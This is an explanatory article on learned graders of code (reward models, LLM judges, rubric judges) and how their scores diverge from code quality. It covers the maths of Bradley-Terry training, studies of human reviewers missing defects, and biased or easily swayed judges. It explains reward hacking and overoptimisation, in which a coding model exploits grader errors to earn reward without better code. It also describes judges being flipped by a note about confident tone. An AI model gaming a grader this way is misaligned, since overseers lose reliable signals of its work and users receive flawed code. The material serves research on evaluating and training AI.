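# Learned graders in place of human code reviewers: how their scores come apart from code quality

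## How a learned grader takes the place of a human code reviewer

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that scores code, or a written review of code, in place of a person. Developers of coding models (language models that write software) use the scores to train those models or to pick the best of several answers. The grader usually learns from what human reviewers have said or done, so its score approximates their judgement, which in turn only approximates how good the code is. A coding model trained hard enough against the score can raise it without writing better code.

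### Code review and code quality

Programmers who share a codebase usually make each change on a separate copy, called a branch, and then open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. The pull request shows the changed lines (the patch), a discussion in which colleagues can comment on particular lines, and the results of automated checks such as tests and security scans. In code review, people other than the author read the patch, ask for changes, and approve or reject it.

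Reviewers look for more than bugs. Microsoft's *Collaborate with pull requests*, a training page for developers, mostly leaves bugs to tests and says a good review catches less obvious problems that could become expensive later.

Four parts of code quality matter here. Correctness means the code does what it should, including on inputs nobody tried. Maintainability means another programmer can understand the code and change it later without breaking it. Efficiency covers running time and memory, and security covers what an attacker could do with the code. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a project on graders for code, uses nearly the same division but counts running time and memory separately. *Actual quality* is how good the code is on all four parts once people use it, including effects that appear only later. *Reviewers' judgement* is what competent human reviewers say about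 the code, most simply whether they would merge it.

### Why training needs a score that people cannot supply

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It receives a task, such as a bug report and the codebase, and produces several attempts. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many tasks. The adjustment depends only on the score, so training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the designers didn't intend.

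A simpler method leaves the policy as it is. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases one can ask how hard the procedure selects for a high score, which is the *optimisation pressure*. It grows with n, or with the length of training. Researchers often track it with the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the policy π₀ it started as:

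$$ \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] $$

How far a policy moves is measured in nats. If a policy stops producing outputs that held half of its probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, each remaining output becomes twice as likely, and the policy has moved ln 2, or about 0.69, nats.

Human reviewers cannot provide the scores at this scale. Suppose a training run has 10,000 tasks with eight attempts at each, and every attempt changes 50 lines. One pass through the tasks would produce four million lines to review. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, a common recommendation for careful review, that would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours.

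Automated tests are the obvious substitute for a human reviewer, and good ones are hard to beat. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the code whenever there is an oracle, meaning something that can decide whether the output is right. Often there is no oracle. Paul and colleagues point out that test-based rewards need code that runs on its own, and most real code depends on other code. Language models can write the missing tests, but many such methods rely on generated tests and generated solutions to confirm one another, which produces brittle or wrong tests. Even tests written for the task may not check what it asks for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, treats whether the tests faithfully express the instruction the model received as a separate question, and its experiments use a model to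 filter out tasks where they do not.

Test suites measure only correctness, not whether code has clear names or a sensible structure, and project maintainers reject many patches that pass every test. Static analysers, which inspect code without running it, help somewhat with security, though mostly by matching known surface patterns. A learned grader needs no test suite or running program, and in principle it can score anything a reviewer would comment on.

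### Three kinds of grader

A *reward model* is a grader trained on human comparisons to output a single number. An *LLM judge* is a language model that has been prompted or further trained to read code and give a verdict or a score. A *rubric judge* is an LLM judge that works through a written list of criteria. For any grader that accepts or rejects code, the most useful error measure is often the *false-positive rate*, the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts as good. This rate has to be reported separately for each kind of defect, because a judge may reject nearly all patches that crash but accept most of those that leak memory.

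Rubrics can be specific. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a training method for software agents, a model writes a new rubric for each bug report. Each criterion has a rule in plain language, a structured description of its target and a weight. The criteria cover things like which functions the agent should find and what kind of edit it should make. The simplest way to calculate a score is a weighted sum. If "changes the parser, not its callers" has a weight of 0.5, "keeps the public interface" 0.3 and "does not rerun the same failing check" 0.2, a patch that meets only the first two scores 0.8, even if it contains a security hole, because no criterion checks for one.

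Developers mostly add such criteria to tests rather than replacing the tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose main reward is the outcome of the task's unit tests, partly to stop the model from earning credit through ineffective changes or easy tests it wrote itself. The other criteria include faults a reviewer might well complain about, such as not running the relevant existing tests after a fix. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a rubric judge to select which attempts a software agent trains on further, and reports better results on the test set. It also describes writing good rubrics as difficult and still largely manual.

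### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it hard to score code consistently out of ten but easier to say which of two patches they prefer, so reward models usually learn from paired comparisons. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), annotators rank or choose among several pieces of code written for the same prompt, and the reward model learns to assign scores that reproduce their choices.

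The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a task x and two patches A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a reviewer prefers A is

$$ P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}} $$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters θ to minimise the loss

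$$ \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\big] $$

where y_c is the patch the reviewer chose, y_r the one the reviewer rejected, and the average runs over all pairs in the data.

For example, a function might crash when it receives an empty list. Patch A handles the empty list explicitly, while patch B wraps the call in a handler that silently discards every error. If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is σ(1.2), about 0.77. If the reviewer does prefer A, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.77, or 0.26, and training widens the difference a little. If the reviewer prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.23, or 1.46, and training pushes to narrow the difference more than three times as strongly.

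The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself. The difference reflects how often reviewers prefer one patch, and doesn't directly measure how much better that patch is. A gap of 1.2 fits the data best when about 77 reviewers in 100 choose A. If 95 in 100 prefer a patch for its tidier names, the gap is nearly 3. If 60 in 100 prefer a patch because its rival would destroy customer data, and the rest don't notice or care, the gap is about 0.4.

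The comparisons can come from existing code changes instead of annotators. Paul and colleagues took many of theirs from GitHub, using single-file changes that were merged through pull requests and not later reverted. They labeled the version after each change as preferred and the version before it as rejected. Several language models had to agree that each change had one clear purpose, such as fixing a vulnerability, and a model then wrote an instruction for the pair. With other sources added, the collection has more than 350,000 pairs. The researchers trained reward models on it with the Bradley-Terry loss and two extra terms, one of which discourages extreme scores.

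They also measured how often more than 40 existing reward models picked the preferred code. Guessing would be right half the time. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model reached 89% on correctness but 66% on readability and maintainability and 61% on running time. The largest Themis model reached 94%, 88% and 85%. Some of that lead is probably due to Themis's familiarity with this kind of data, because the same mining procedure supplied part of both the training pairs and the test pairs, though from different repositories and years. Picking the better of two existing files is also a less demanding test than serving as a training target. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, found no well-documented study that used such a model as a reward and then measured readability and maintainability with independent instruments.

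### From actual quality to the grader's score

Three quantities form a chain:

**actual quality → reviewers' judgement → grader's score**

Error enters at both arrows. The *reviewer gap* is the difference between what reviewers say of the code and how good it is. The *grader gap* is the difference between the grader's score and what reviewers would have said. If all three quantities sit on one scale, with Q for actual quality, H for the human judgement and G for the grader's score, then

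$$ G - Q = (G - H) + (H - Q) $$

Suppose a patch deserves 4 out of 10, but reviewers would give it 6 because they miss a memory leak. The grader gives it 7 because it also overrates long comments. Two of the three extra points come from the reviewers' error and one from the grader's. Training the grader on more comparisons from the same reviewers could eventually remove its one-point error, but not the other two points, because a grader that copied these reviewers perfectly would also miss the leak.

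The optimiser, whether reinforcement learning or best-of-n, receives only the grader's score, G. A point the policy gains by fixing a leak in the code has the same effect on training as a point it gains by lengthening the comments.

Some graders learn from another model's ratings instead of human ones. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) describes a scorer trained to rate code files from 0 to 1 on readability, robustness and engineering discipline, using labels from a stronger language model, Qwen3-Coder-32B. The scorer therefore approximates another grader, and human judgement enters only through what the stronger model had already learned.

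No one can measure code quality directly, so experiments check a grader against a *gold standard*, a better measure such as hidden tests, expert review or a stronger model. Each of these also differs from actual quality in its own way, which limits how reliable the results are.

When the model under training reviews code instead of writing it, the grader scores its comments on somebody else's patch, so a good review of a terrible patch deserves a high score. The quality of the review depends on whether the comments are true, whether they concern something important, and whether they improve the code. But the grader may see only the text of the review, and a confident comment about a nonexistent bug can read much like a comment about a real one.

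### Misspecification is not overfitting

A reward is *misspecified* when it favours something other than what its designers want. The problem is older than learned graders. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) recounts how researchers once trained translation and summarisation systems to maximise word overlap with a reference text, and got systems that scored well while producing language that was not fluent. The overlap counts were accurate, but overlap was not what the researchers wanted. Gehrmann argues more broadly that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics both stand in for human judgement and so share the same weaknesses.

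Misspecification is a property of the reward. A misspecified reward can still be useful, because under light optimisation a higher score often comes with better code. *Overoptimisation* is the regime in which the grader's score still rises while actual quality falls. In *reward hacking*, the policy exploits the grader's mistakes to earn a high score instead of doing the task well.

Overoptimisation is easy to mistake for overfitting, since in both cases a training curve looks healthy while something else gets worse. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes them by whether the examples or the measure changes. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model has improved at earning the reward, even on new examples, but the reward no longer tracks the goal.

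| | Grader's score, training tasks | Grader's score, new tasks | Gold standard, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | rises | stalls or falls | stalls or falls |
| Overoptimisation | rises | rises | falls |

Overfitting and overoptimisation can occur together. A reward model can overfit its training comparisons, and the resulting errors become part of the grader gap, which the policy can learn to exploit. Testing on held-out tasks, the usual safeguard against overfitting, does not reveal overoptimisation if the same grader scores the results. An overoptimised policy will pass because the grader makes the same mistakes on the new tasks. Developers can detect the decline in code quality only by checking the code with a different measure.

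## What human reviewers measure and what they miss

A grader trained on reviewers' judgements inherits the gap between those judgements and code quality. Reviewers object to much code that passes tests, but they also miss many defects, and some of the problems a patch causes arise only after they have approved it.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The most direct comparison of tests with reviewers is a March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The study looked at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch for each issue, and the benchmark counts the patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR wanted to know how many of the passing patches the projects would accept.

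Four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a main reason when they requested changes.

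METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. To allow for that strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

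Many of the complaints were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. Others were about patches that broke something elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the issue, even though the tests had passed. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but drew more complaints about core functionality, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

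Some of the rejected patches were nearly ready to merge. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they would merge, and if 80% of the way counts as success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 35 points to 24. Objections to nearly finished patches therefore explain about a third of the gap. The rest comes from patches that the maintainers thought needed more work.

METR does not claim that the models are incapable of meeting the standard, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers worked on old issues without the projects' automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weak, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when only the best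 model of each period is included.

METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The adjusted score of 50% in the example above could then be anywhere from 42% to 62%, which would still leave a gap.

Two other projects support the finding that tests leave out much of what reviewers value. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. For this benchmark, maintainers wrote down what they require before merging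 a patch. Their reasons to block one include poor performance and changes outside the task's scope. They consider readability and style desirable, but would not necessarily block a merge over them.

The gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers persists in models newer than those METR studied. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the leading system passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. The best model scored 45.5% on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026. FrontierCode's tasks are different and harder, so the difference between the two scores does not measure the gap.

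### Random disagreement and shared blind spots

That experienced maintainers rejected a third of the patches their own projects had merged shows how noisy review is. For training a grader, it matters a great deal whether such errors are random or shared. Suppose reviewer i gives a patch the score H_i, and write

$$ H_i = Q + b + e_i $$

where Q is the patch's actual quality, b is an error that all the reviewers share, and e_i is a random error that differs from reviewer to reviewer, with mean zero and variance σ². If m reviewers score the patch independently, the expected squared error of their average is

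$$ \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar H - Q)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} $$

The patch with the overlooked memory leak deserves 4 out of 10, but reviewers give it 6 on average. If their scores have a standard deviation of 2, the expected squared error of their average score is 8 with one reviewer and 4.25 with sixteen. Adding more reviewers never brings it below 4, because averaging doesn't remove the 2-point error they share.

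A reward model can average out random errors even if each pair of patches gets only one label, since mistakes on thousands of similar pairs largely cancel. If 90% of reviewers prefer patch A to patch B, the Bradley-Terry model fits a score difference of 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, the share for A falls to 74% and the difference to about 1.0. The grader still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin. If reviewers tend to miss the same kind of flaw, however, their errors don't cancel and can reverse the ranking.

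METR's 68% probably mixes both kinds of error, along with changes in the projects' standards since the original merge. The adjusted gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell from the data whether the project is stricter or only this maintainer is. If one person labels a whole training set, their tastes behave like an error shared by every label, and collecting more labels from them does not reduce it.

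### How often reviewers miss defects

Experiments with planted defects can directly measure what reviewers miss, because the researchers know what is wrong with the code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. Every version contained an ordinary bug in a corner case and one of two security flaws. One flaw was an SQL injection, where the code pasted a user's text straight into a database query, which lets an attacker alter the query. The other was that the code accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could profit by entering a negative number.

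The participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After they had reviewed the change, the researchers warned them that it contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

| Planted defect | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |
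| Corner-case bug | 146 | 76 | 0 | 70 |

55% of the reviewers missed the security flaw at first, and 48% missed the ordinary corner-case bug. SQL injection and the unchecked quantity have the same root cause, and checking the input would fix either, but SQL injection is a standard textbook example. Reviewers who caught it often said that it was common and easy to notice. Eight of those who never found the unchecked quantity mistook the corner-case bug for the vulnerability.

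The results also show why a majority vote does not help catch a flaw that most reviewers miss. If five reviewers examine the code independently at these detection rates, a majority will notice the SQL injection 76% of the time, compared with 65% for one reviewer. For the unchecked quantity, the rate falls from 21% to 7%. Rejecting a patch whenever any of the five finds a flaw would catch the unchecked quantity 70% of the time, but it would also reject a good patch whenever one reviewer mistakenly reported a flaw.

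Reviewers miss some flaws because they aren't looking for them. In an experiment with 150 participants, *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist matched the flaws in the code. Instructions to annotators can therefore remove some of the errors they share, provided the people writing the instructions know what to ask for. Assistance from a language model is less certain to help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

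The participants in these experiments reviewed unfamiliar code for a study, and maintainers who know their project may do better. Merged code still has many defects, however. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster, and re-ran 30 that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. All 30 included changes to tests, so they are not a random sample.

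In the larger collection of 1,262 performance fixes, the best predictors of a merge were the agent's track record in the project and how often the project accepted agents' work in general. The researchers found no comparable difference in the content of the fixes or in the tests and measurements that came with them. Merges are easier to collect than reviewers' labels and can replace them in training data, and Paul and colleagues built many of their comparisons from merged changes. A grader trained on merges may therefore learn partly how much a project trusts the author. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found most agent-written pull requests get no human review.

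Human-written code that has gone through review has similar problems. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged. Some of the differences may only reflect stricter criteria, but Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code, and once a security vulnerability.

### Costs that appear only when the code changes

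Some defects do no harm until somebody extends the code. Lu and colleagues describe a task from a C++ project that required creating a function, LOG_WARNING, and sending all warnings through it. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The project's maintainer treated this as a reason to block the patch, so reviewers can sometimes foresee such problems.

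Larger design mistakes are harder to judge from one patch. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents cope with the consequences of their own earlier decisions. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and must extend its earlier code without seeing the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a search tool for Python files. At successive checkpoints, it adds support for two more programming languages, search by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three further languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout its first version can pass the first checkpoint but has to rewrite much of its code at the second and fifth.

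The researchers track two properties of the code besides correctness. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. *Structural erosion* measures how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function f gets a mass

$$ \mathrm{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)} $$

where CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 30, and ten functions of 25 lines with complexity 4, the masses are 300 and ten times 20, and erosion is 300/500, or 0.6.

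None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average cost of completing a checkpoint more than doubled from start to end. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those repositories.

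Telling the agents to avoid verbose and over-engineered code improved their initial code. For GPT 5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next.

Orlanski and colleagues found that problems accumulate after a patch passes its tests, but they did not ask human reviewers to judge the early versions, so their results don't show how many of those problems a good reviewer would have predicted. Erosion is also only a proxy for how hard code is to change, and a small tool built from scratch is not closely comparable to an established repository.

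Data from real projects are mixed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. Information available at merge, such as review activity, barely helped predict which pull requests would need a fix. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that none of five agents caused more follow-up changes per line than humans did. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more changes of every other kind. All of these follow-up periods may be too short for design problems to appear.

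Reviewers normally label a change when they review it, and nobody corrects the label if the change later causes problems. Paul and colleagues excluded changes that projects later reverted, which takes some of these later problems into account, but few bad design decisions end in a revert.

### From one favourable label to the training data

Suppose an online shop sometimes loses a sale because the connection to the bank times out, and a developer asks for a fix. Patch A contains this function:

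```python
def charge_with_retry(order):
    """Charge the customer, retrying if the bank times out."""
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return bank.charge(order.card, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed(order)
```

The code is short and clear, and it passes a test that simulates a timeout. But a timeout can also occur when the bank has taken the money and only the confirmation is lost, and the function then charges the customer again. Patch B avoids this by sending the order number with every request, so the bank recognises a repeat. It changes four more files and has no explanatory comment. Researchers planted comparable errors in the experiment for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which compares "silent" defects that pass all the checks before a merge with blatant ones that fail them. Participants could find a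 silent defect only by inspecting the code closely, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests.

Imagine that 100 reviewers compare the two patches. Twenty notice the double charge and choose B, while the other eighty choose A because it is simpler. The training data usually include only the choices, not the reasons for them, so the one comment that explains the double charge is lost. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score A higher than B by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

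If all 100 reviewers instead notice the double charge and prefer B, but 20 click the wrong button, the split is again 80 to 20, and the reward model scores B higher by 1.39. The reviewers agree equally often in both cases, so high agreement does not show that the majority is right.

Testing the grader on new comparisons will not expose the error if the same kind of reviewer labels them, because a preference for the simple retry will count as correct. A coding model trained against this grader then earns more reward for code that can charge a customer twice than for code that cannot, and it may learn to win reviewers' approval without writing more correct code.

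## Where graders of code disagree with developers

A grader makes its own mistakes in addition to those it learns from reviewers. Researchers can measure this grader gap before anyone uses the scores to train a coding model, by showing developers and graders the same code and comparing their choices. Most such studies test LLM judges.

### Predicting which code a developer will choose

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders on choices developers made while working. Its framework, TRACE, covers three settings, with about 500 pairs of responses in each. In code completion, a programmer chose between two suggestions in an editor. In instructed editing, the programmer selected some code, described a change and chose between two edited versions. In chat, a user chose between two answers to a programming request. The graders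 were seven general-purpose models (including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1), four models fine-tuned for judging, and two small reward models.

Language models often favour the first or second response because of its position. To control for this *position bias*, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and measured accuracy on the pairs where the judge chose the same response both times. By this measure, the best judge in each setting was only 6 to 18 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

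| Setting | Best judge | Accuracy on stable verdicts | Accuracy on all pairs | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 56% | 83% |
| Instructed edits | Skywork Critic 70B | 56% | 32% | 67% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 67% | 24% | 70% |

Accuracy on all pairs appears to count a verdict as wrong if it changed when the two responses were swapped. If so, random guessing would score 25%, and Atla Selene 1 gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 36% of the chat pairs, the only pairs its 67% accuracy covers. Claude Sonnet 4 would have done so on about 82% of the completion pairs. The reward models score each response separately, so order can't affect them, but they did worse than guessing on edits and barely better than guessing in chat.

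The last column gives the share of pairs on which a majority of human annotators made the same choice as the original user. Developers' tastes differ, so this share is a fairer standard for the judges than 100%. However, it is based on only 30 pairs per setting, so the 67% for edits could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. The judges clearly do worse than the annotators on completions. In chat, the best judge comes close to the annotators' figure, but only on the minority of pairs where its verdict was stable.

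### What the judges weigh differently

To find out why judges and developers disagree, Mittal and colleagues broke the choices down into criteria. GPT-4o proposed some by comparing sample pairs, and others came from three engineers' explanations of their own choices. After merging similar criteria, they had ten for each setting. GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on each criterion i, setting s_i to 1 if the second response met it better, −1 if the first did, and 0 if they were equal.

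A logistic regression then predicts the choice from the marks. Apart from a constant, the model is

$$ P(\text{second response chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Big) $$

This model has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between two scores written as a weighted sum of criteria. The weight β_i shows how strongly choices are associated with criterion i when the other criteria are equal. The researchers fitted the model once to the developers' choices and once to each judge's. If a judge's weight on a criterion is higher than the developers', the judge overweights it.

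For code completion, GPT-5 weighted explicitness and clarity 0.50 lower than the developers did, and functional and logical alignment 0.57 higher. If developers chose the clearer of two otherwise equal completions 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41), a judge with GPT-5's weight on clarity would choose it only 48% of the time (log-odds of 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09).

The researchers pooled the judges and found eight criteria with a significant gap. These include the two above, which the judges as a group misweighted in the same directions as GPT-5. Judges also gave too little weight to clarity in edits. In chat, they gave too much weight to explanations of the code and too little to detail specific to the user's problem. Developers tended to prefer the shorter explanations.

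In one example of this trade-off, two completions had to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a share price no higher than that day's. One handled the first day explicitly and started its loop on the second, while the other started its loop on the first. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the other.

Some of the gaps between judges and developers may be noise. A judge that answered at random would give every criterion zero weight, so it would seem to underweight whatever developers care about. Noise can't explain why judges favour long explanations when developers avoid them. The results for individual judges are less reliable than the pooled ones. Thirteen judges and 30 criteria make 390 comparisons. About 20 of these would be significant at the 95% level by chance, and the researchers found 35 that were.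 The judges also differ from one another. On edits, DeepSeek-R1 underweights clarity and Skywork Critic overweights it.

Disagreeing with developers doesn't always make a judge worse. A programmer who accepts a completion within seconds may give too little weight to whether it works. If a judge gives this more weight, its scores will differ from the programmer's judgement but may be closer to actual quality, because the grader gap and the reviewer gap can partly cancel. In the payment example, such a judge might give the higher score to the patch that avoids the double charge.

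### Pairs with a known right answer

Testing graders on code that is definitely right or wrong removes differences of taste. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. The tasks come from programming contests and involve writing a solution, repairing a faulty one, or writing a test case. Unit tests or known outputs determined which response was correct, and the judges had to choose without running the code.

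Of 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 82%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 80%. Models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer did far better than those that don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59%, and several models fine-tuned for judging scored 56% or 57%. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code, reached 55%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, but low scores there are partly a result of how the benchmark defines difficulty, which is by how many strong judges fail.

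The judges' accuracy depended on the order of the two responses and on which model wrote them, neither of which should matter. Swapping the order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed least. Twelve judges were right 79% of the time on average when comparing solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 62% of the time for solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably because the problems on which a stronger model sometimes fails are harder and its mistakes subtler. If so, judging will become more difficult as coding models improve.

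Comparing two responses is also easier for a model than scoring one. When Jiang and colleagues asked ten open models to rate each solution separately from 1 to 5, the models gave both solutions the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied the rest. Training often requires a score for a single attempt, so a judge's accuracy on pairs can overstate how informative its individual scores would be.

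### Keeping the code and changing the prompt

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the same pairs to test how much a judge's verdict depends on the code. They left both responses unchanged and added a short note to the prompt describing each one. One version of the note described the first response as confident in tone and the second as hesitant. Other versions described the first as a refined revision of the second, or as longer and more detailed. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and a commercial GPT model.

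Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced the largest swings. These are its results on code generation:

| Note about the first response | Accuracy if the first is correct | Accuracy if the second is correct | Share of verdicts for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| Refined revision | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| Longer and more detailed | 30% | 72% | 29% |

With the one-sentence note about tone, the judge chose the first response in almost every pair. Its accuracy over both orders was 50%, the same as guessing, but a researcher who tested only pairs with the correct response first would conclude that the note had made the judge excellent. Without any note its accuracy was 53%, so this model could hardly tell the two programs apart to begin with.

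Stronger judges' accuracy changed less, but still substantially. On test cases, the GPT model's accuracy fell from 77% to 61% when the note credited the correct response with rich formatting and entertaining trivia, and rose to 84% when the note credited it with a confident tone. The correct response always came first in the GPT runs, so the rise may only mean that the model favoured whichever response the note praised. Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed by up to 16.5 percentage points, but it returned a usable verdict in only 44% of cases.

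Some of the notes would be legitimate evidence if they were true. A revision edited for correctness is probably better than the draft, and a judge has some reason to rely on its own instructions. But a confident tone has no bearing on whether a program works.

Repeating the question would not reveal that the note about tone was influencing Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, because following the note made its verdicts more consistent. The model gave the same verdict twice on 59% of the code-generation pairs without the note and on 86% with it.

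### Why explicit rules are easier to judge than taste

The evidence most favourable to learned graders comes from a task with clear rules. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) had coding agents build 20 software projects, mostly in C++, from written specifications. A language model then reviewed the submissions for violations of explicit requirements, such as using a forbidden library, omitting a required file or changing a protected template. Several human experts independently reviewed the same submissions, and the model's verdicts matched their majority verdict 85.2% of the time.

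Such a figure could be worthless if nearly every submission followed the rules, because a judge that approved everything would also score highly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side finds a violation, then

$$ \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} $$

*ProjDevBench* reports a kappa of 0.710 between the model and the experts. Their observed agreement was 0.852, so the agreement expected by chance must be about 0.49, which means violations and non-violations were fairly evenly mixed. The model and the experts disagreed 71% less often than chance would predict. The model's scores for qualities such as readability also correlated strongly with the experts' average scores. It therefore ranked submissions in much the same order as the experts, but it could still have been too generous to all of them.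 The paper's main text does not name the judge model or give the number of submissions in this check.

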